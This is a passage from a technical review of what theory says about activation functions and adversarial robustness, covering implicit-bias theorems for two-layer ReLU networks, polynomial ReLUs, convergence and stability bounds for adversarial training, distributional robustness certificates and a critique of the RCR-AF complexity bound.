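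The most direct comparison between a smooth activation function and a curvature penalty comes from single-step adversarial training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, ReLU with GradAlign reached 44.0% under AutoAttack and softplus without it reached 43.0%. Similar results would be expected if both methods work by reducing curvature, but blanking out pixels gave a ReLU network 44.2% without penalising curvature. The three methods may have little in common beyond preventing the collapse. Measuring gradient alignment in all three networks would show whether they also became equally close to linear, and adding GradAlign to the softplus network would show whether the penalty improves its accuracy further.

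## What has been proved about activations and robustness

A theorem can isolate an activation function's effect more cleanly than an experiment can, if its assumptions resemble the networks people train. Most of the relevant theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, and several hold only for a particular activation function. Some of the most detailed theorems show that ordinary training, without adversarial examples, can produce fragile ReLU networks even when robust ones exist.

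### Ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) analysed two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, or gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training set has m points in d dimensions, each of length √d and nearly orthogonal to the others. They proved that some ReLU network classifies every point correctly and resists all perturbations shorter than a fixed fraction of √d. But they also proved that if each class has a fixed share of the points, gradient flow converges to a network that a perturbation of length about √(d/m) can fool at every training point.

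The proof depends on where training ends up. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, it can always lower its loss further by enlarging its weights. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction settles. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showed that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution to

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta,x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every training point}$$

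where yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class. Vardi and colleagues showed that every network meeting these conditions is fragile. Their result therefore holds for any width and any starting weights, provided the training loss gets low enough.

This argument requires a homogeneous network, meaning that multiplying all the weights and biases by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU and LeakyReLU networks have this property, but softplus, SiLU and GELU networks do not. The theorem therefore cannot show whether those functions would do better.

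The theorem also limits the size of the training set. Even if the points are perfectly orthogonal, there can be at most (d + 1)/3 of them. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, the limit is 1,024 images, but the training set has 50,000. Vardi and colleagues proved a second version that limits only the number of points exactly on the margin. In their experiments, the same kind of perturbation also fooled networks on almost all points in much larger datasets.

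Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, replaced the nearly orthogonal points with nearly orthogonal clusters, which allows many more training points and extends the result to unseen points. Gradient flow then finds a network that classifies clean test points well, but a perturbation of length about √(d/k) fools it on almost all of them, where k is the number of clusters. However, the clusters must be few and tight. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem allows at most nine, even if their centres are orthogonal and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.018.

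### The geometry of orthogonal clusters

Suppose there are 16 clusters, eight in each class, whose centres are orthogonal and have length 1. Let x₁ to x₁₆ be a point's components along the centres. The simplest network that training might find has one ReLU unit for each class:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{8}x_k\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=9}^{16}x_k\Big)$$

At the centre of a positive cluster, one of the first eight components is 1 and the rest are 0, so the output is 1. An attacker can subtract 1/16 from each of the first eight components and add 1/16 to each of the others. The sum of the first eight falls from 1 to 0.5 and the sum of the others rises from 0 to 0.5, so the output drops to 0. The perturbation's length is only 0.25 because all sixteen small changes lower the output.

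The robust network in the proof by Frei and colleagues has one unit with a threshold for each cluster. At this scale, each unit computes ReLU(4xₖ − 2), so it switches on only when xₖ exceeds 0.5. The same perturbation lowers the output at the centre from 2 to 1.75 and leaves the other 15 units off. An attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.5 to bring the output to zero.

A rough calculation, not taken from the papers, suggests why training leads to the fragile network. A unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v adds at least |v|·‖w‖ to ½‖θ‖². The total is about 5.7 for the two-unit network and about 35.8 for the 16-unit network once the latter is rescaled to give outputs of 1 and −1 at the centres. The second total is larger because each of the 16 units needs its own weights and threshold.

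Both networks use ReLU, so the corner in ReLU does not explain the difference in their robustness. Using LeakyReLU, which has a nonzero slope for negative inputs, may not help. Frei and colleagues cite proofs that, under further assumptions, two-layer LeakyReLU networks converge to a linear classifier on separable data, and even the best linear classifier for these 16 clusters fails at a distance of 0.25.

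### How a polynomial ReLU changes the solution

Changing the activation function can make training prefer the robust solution. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, used clusters with orthogonal centres and replaced each ReLU unit with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

At p = 1 the activation is ReLU. If x has length 1 and the unit is active, its output is ‖w‖ times the p-th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A higher p therefore makes the unit respond more selectively to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

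The argument follows the early part of training from very small weights, when units change direction before they grow. Each unit with a positive outgoing weight turns towards the positive cluster centres that activate it and away from the negative ones. The pull of each centre is proportional to p·cos^(p−1) of its angle to the unit. Suppose a unit has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two positive centres and is orthogonal to the rest:

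| p | Pull of the nearer centre | Pull of the farther centre | How the unit turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | towards the average of the two |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | not at all |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.08 | towards the nearer centre |

At p = 1, both centres pull equally on a unit, so units come to share the average direction of their class. At p = 3, the nearer centre pulls harder, so different units align with different clusters. The size of the weights suggests the same threshold. In the 16-cluster example, one unit shared by eight clusters needs |v|·‖w‖ = 8^(p/2) to output 1 at each centre, which is 2.8 at p = 1, 8 at p = 2 and 22.6 at p = 3. Eight separate units need a total of 8.

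Without the higher power, separate units would not be enough to make the network robust. With p = 1 and no thresholds, a perturbation of length 0.33 would fool a network with one unit per cluster, because small increases in eight components of the wrong class add up. With p = 3, an increase of 0.1 contributes only 0.001, and the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.71 however many clusters there are.

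Min and Vidal proved that the network with separate units is robust for p of at least 2. They also proved how units change direction early in training, but only for a simplified dataset with one training point at each centre. They conjecture, but have not proved, that complete training reaches the robust network. Their experiments support this conjecture on artificial data with ten clusters, using a network of 2,000 units with initial weights of about 10⁻⁷.

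They also trained 500-unit networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Robustness under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLU. The theory suggests the units should learn individual digits, but they did not, so something else may have caused the gain.

These results do not show that smoothness or low curvature improves robustness by itself. The squared ReLU is smooth, but in the example above it does not bias units towards a single cluster. The cubed ReLU does, although its second derivative, 6x, has no upper limit. All versions output zero for negative inputs, so their response to those inputs cannot explain the difference. The theorem shows that an activation function can affect robustness by changing which solution training finds, but adversarial training has a different objective and may not lead to the same solution.

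### Convergence of adversarial training in wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training can fit its training images under attack in extremely wide networks. In these networks, each weight moves so little that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. They treat the attack as an opponent that chooses a new loss at every step. A standard result about such games then guarantees that, at some point in training, the loss under the training attack is within ε of the best worst-case loss available near the starting weights.

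Their ReLU theorem covers networks of any depth but adds a projection step, which moves the weights back whenever they stray too far from their starting values. Their theorem for smooth activation functions covers only two layers but needs no projection. It assumes that

$$|\sigma'(z)-\sigma'(z')|\le C\,|z-z'|$$

for some constant C. The smallest such C is the maximum curvature. Softplus with α = 1,000 qualifies with C = 250, as does SiLU with C = 0.5, so the theorem does not favour either low or moderate curvature.

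*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) removed the projection for two-layer ReLU networks. At least for two layers, then, the method of proof had required the extra step, not a defect of ReLU, so the step does not show that smooth functions make adversarial training easier. Gao and colleagues had already conjectured that it was unnecessary in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also reduced the required width. To guarantee a low loss, and not just one close to the best nearby, there must be a robust network near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues could guarantee this for the squared ReLU only with a width exponential in the number of input dimensions. Zhang and colleagues needed a width polynomial in

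$$d\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\gamma},\qquad \gamma\le\Delta(\Delta-2\rho)$$

where n is the number of training images, ε the target loss, Δ the smallest distance between two images and ρ the attack's maximum length. Images have length 1. If all images are at least 1.22 apart and ρ is 0.05, γ can be 1.36 and the exponent is below 1. But if two images are only 0.2 apart, γ is at most 0.02 and the exponent is at least 50. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out the few CIFAR-10 images that are very close to another.

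The deep ReLU theorem is no closer to practical networks, because the width it requires grows with the sixteenth power of the depth. For 18 layers and a target of ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10²⁷ units per layer, ignoring unstated constants, even with the smallest allowed movement of the weights set to 1. ResNet-18 has at most 512 channels in a layer.

These theorems concern loss on the training images under the attack used in training, so they do not address robust overfitting. They also do not compare how quickly different activation functions reach a low loss.

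Gao and colleagues also proved a result that holds for any activation function. To fit any n sufficiently separated points robustly, a model needs a VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, that grows with n times the input dimension d. Without the robustness requirement, a VC dimension of about n log n is enough. This is consistent with the finding in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that networks can be too small for adversarial training, but it does not show that a smooth activation function would make up for the missing capacity.

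### Why a smooth activation leaves corners in the objective

The inner maximisation in adversarial training can make the objective non-smooth even when the activation function has a continuous slope, which the smoothness view credits with making the objective smoother. For any fixed perturbation, the loss of a smooth network changes smoothly with its weights. But the attacker picks the worst perturbation, and a small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst, which makes the slope of the objective jump.

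The simplest example is a classifier with one pixel x, one weight θ and the score θx, where the correct class requires a positive score. An attacker with budget ε lowers the score by ε|θ|, so the logistic loss becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\theta x-\epsilon|\theta|)}\right)$$

With x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the slope is −0.3 just below θ = 0 and −0.2 just above it, because the attacker raises the pixel when θ is negative and lowers it when θ is positive. The network has no activation function, so the jump in slope comes entirely from the attack.

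The worst-case loss in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) has a similar corner because it includes the length of a weight vector, which is not smooth where the vector is zero. Gradient flow on the last layer still never raises the training loss in that setting, so such corners do not necessarily prevent training from working.

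### Stability and the size of the training set

Corners in the objective may matter more for overfitting. Stability analysis measures how much a trained network would change if one training example were replaced. If the network would change very little, its loss on new data should be close to its training loss. For smooth convex losses, the resulting upper bound on the difference between the two, called the generalisation gap, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. For non-smooth losses, the bound has an additional term that does not shrink as n grows.

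Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, argued that such corners make adversarial training less stable than ordinary training. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, objected that their bound does not depend on the attack's budget. The bound allows as much overfitting at a budget near zero, where adversarial training is almost ordinary training, as at 16/255.

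They derived a bound that does depend on the budget. Let g be the ordinary loss and h the loss at the worst permitted perturbation. They assume that changing the image by a distance r changes the weight gradient of g by at most Lₓr, and that changing the weights changes it by at most L_θ times the distance moved. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta h(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta h(\theta_2)\|\le L_\theta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2L_x\epsilon$$

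The last term resembles the constant C that *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* attributes to ReLU's corner. This term comes from the attack instead, because the worst perturbations for two nearby sets of weights can be up to 2ε apart.

To see how this limits stability, imagine training twice on datasets that differ in one image. At most steps, both runs use the same image, but their gradients can still differ by 2Lₓε even when their weights are almost equal. With step size α, the runs can therefore drift apart by 2αLₓε per step. On average, once every n steps, they use the differing image, which can add another 2αL, where L is the largest possible weight gradient. For a loss that is convex in the weights, adding up the steps gives

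$$\text{generalisation gap}\le L\left(2L_x\epsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_t\alpha_t$$

If L and Lₓ are both 1, ε is 8/255 and n is 50,000, the two terms in the bracket are about 0.063 and 0.00004. More data shrinks only the second term. Stopping early lowers the bound by reducing the sum of the step sizes, which fits the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

But this is an upper limit, and real networks may stay far below it. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, extra unlabelled images removed most of the gap, although the bound has a large term that more data does not change. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so the distance between the two runs can also grow by a constant factor at each step.

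Xiao and colleagues do not assume a particular activation function, but ReLU violates their smoothness assumption. They defend the assumption by citing proofs that very wide ReLU networks have an almost smooth loss. For smooth activation functions, curvature may affect the limit on the gap through the constant Lₓ. The weight gradient contains σ', and how fast σ' changes with the image depends on σ''. Higher maximum curvature can therefore raise Lₓ and loosen the limit.

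This is the clearest theoretical support for the view that low curvature limits overfitting, although Xiao and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. It applies to the gap, not to robust test accuracy. Lₓ also depends on the weights, which can grow during training and offset the effect of a gentler activation function.

Later work looks for the source of instability in other parts of training. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) adds information about the data distribution to the bounds, which still grow with the budget. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) changes the training algorithm, splitting the problem into a non-smooth inner part and a smooth outer part. This suggests that training can handle corners in the objective without a new activation function.

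In 2025, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* attributed robust overfitting in PGD training to the attack's sign function. If a pixel's gradient changes from −0.001 to 0.001, its PGD step reverses direction but stays the same size, so two nearly identical networks can train on quite different perturbations. A smooth activation function makes the gradient change more gradually but does not remove the sign function's jump at zero.

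### Certificates that need a smooth activation

Adversarial training can have a smooth objective if the attacker's problem is strongly concave, meaning that the loss curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere as the image changes. The attacker then has a single worst perturbation, which changes gradually as the weights change. Xiao and colleagues credit this result to Sinha and colleagues but point out that the losses of real networks are not strongly concave.

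Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi got around this in 2018 by charging the attacker for distance instead of setting a fixed budget:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,x)=\max_\delta\left[L(\theta,x+\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\right]$$

Here γ is the weight on the distance penalty, unrelated to the separation between images above. If the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian is always below γ, the expression in brackets is strongly concave, so gradient ascent can reliably find its maximum. Rearranging the definition of φ_γ gives a certificate: if an attacker's perturbations have an average squared length of ρ, the average loss cannot exceed the average of φ_γ plus γρ/2.

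This inequality holds for any activation function, including ReLU, but smoothness matters for calculating φ_γ. Suppose the loss near an image is ReLU(δ − 0.02) and γ is 10. The slope is zero at δ = 0, so gradient ascent stays there and returns 0. The true value is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, reached at δ = 0.1, so the reported certificate would be too low. Raising γ does not always solve the problem, because a corner closer to the image than 1/(2γ) causes the same failure.

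For a softplus unit with a weight of 1, any γ above α/4 is enough. Low curvature helps because it allows a lower γ, which lets the certificate cover larger perturbations. In a deep network, however, the bound on the loss's curvature also depends on the weights of every layer, so the required γ can be very large. The certificate bounds the average loss for perturbations of a given average Euclidean length, but it does not establish how many images a network would classify correctly when every pixel can change by 8/255.

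### The complexity bound for RCR-AF

RCR-AF, the softplus with limits on its input, came with a theoretical claim of its own. Yu and colleagues started from a known upper bound on a network's Rademacher complexity:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\left(\prod_i k_i\right)\left(\sum_i\left(\frac{b_i}{k_i}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

In this formula, c limits the length of the images, kᵢ limits how much layer i can stretch its input, and bᵢ is another limit on the size of that layer's weights. They argued that the limits on each unit's input multiply kᵢ and bᵢ by factors of at most 1.

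The calculation for kᵢ appears to be wrong. Restricting a unit's input limits the size of its output, but for a bound of this kind, kᵢ must also limit how far apart a layer can move two nearby inputs. For example, if a unit has weights (3, 0) and input limits of ±1, the paper's formula reduces k from 3 to 1 for images of length 1. But the images (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.995), which are about 0.1 apart, give activation inputs of 0 and 0.3. Both are within the limits, so the layer still stretches the distance between the images by a factor of 3.

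The bound is also derived only for unperturbed inputs, so even a correct version would not directly limit the robust generalisation gap.

The bound does not depend on curvature either. Without the input limits, the only property of the activation function that affects it is its steepest slope, which is 1 for both softplus and ReLU and about 1.10 for SiLU. The bound therefore cannot explain why softplus without limits beat ReLU in the group's 2026 experiments.
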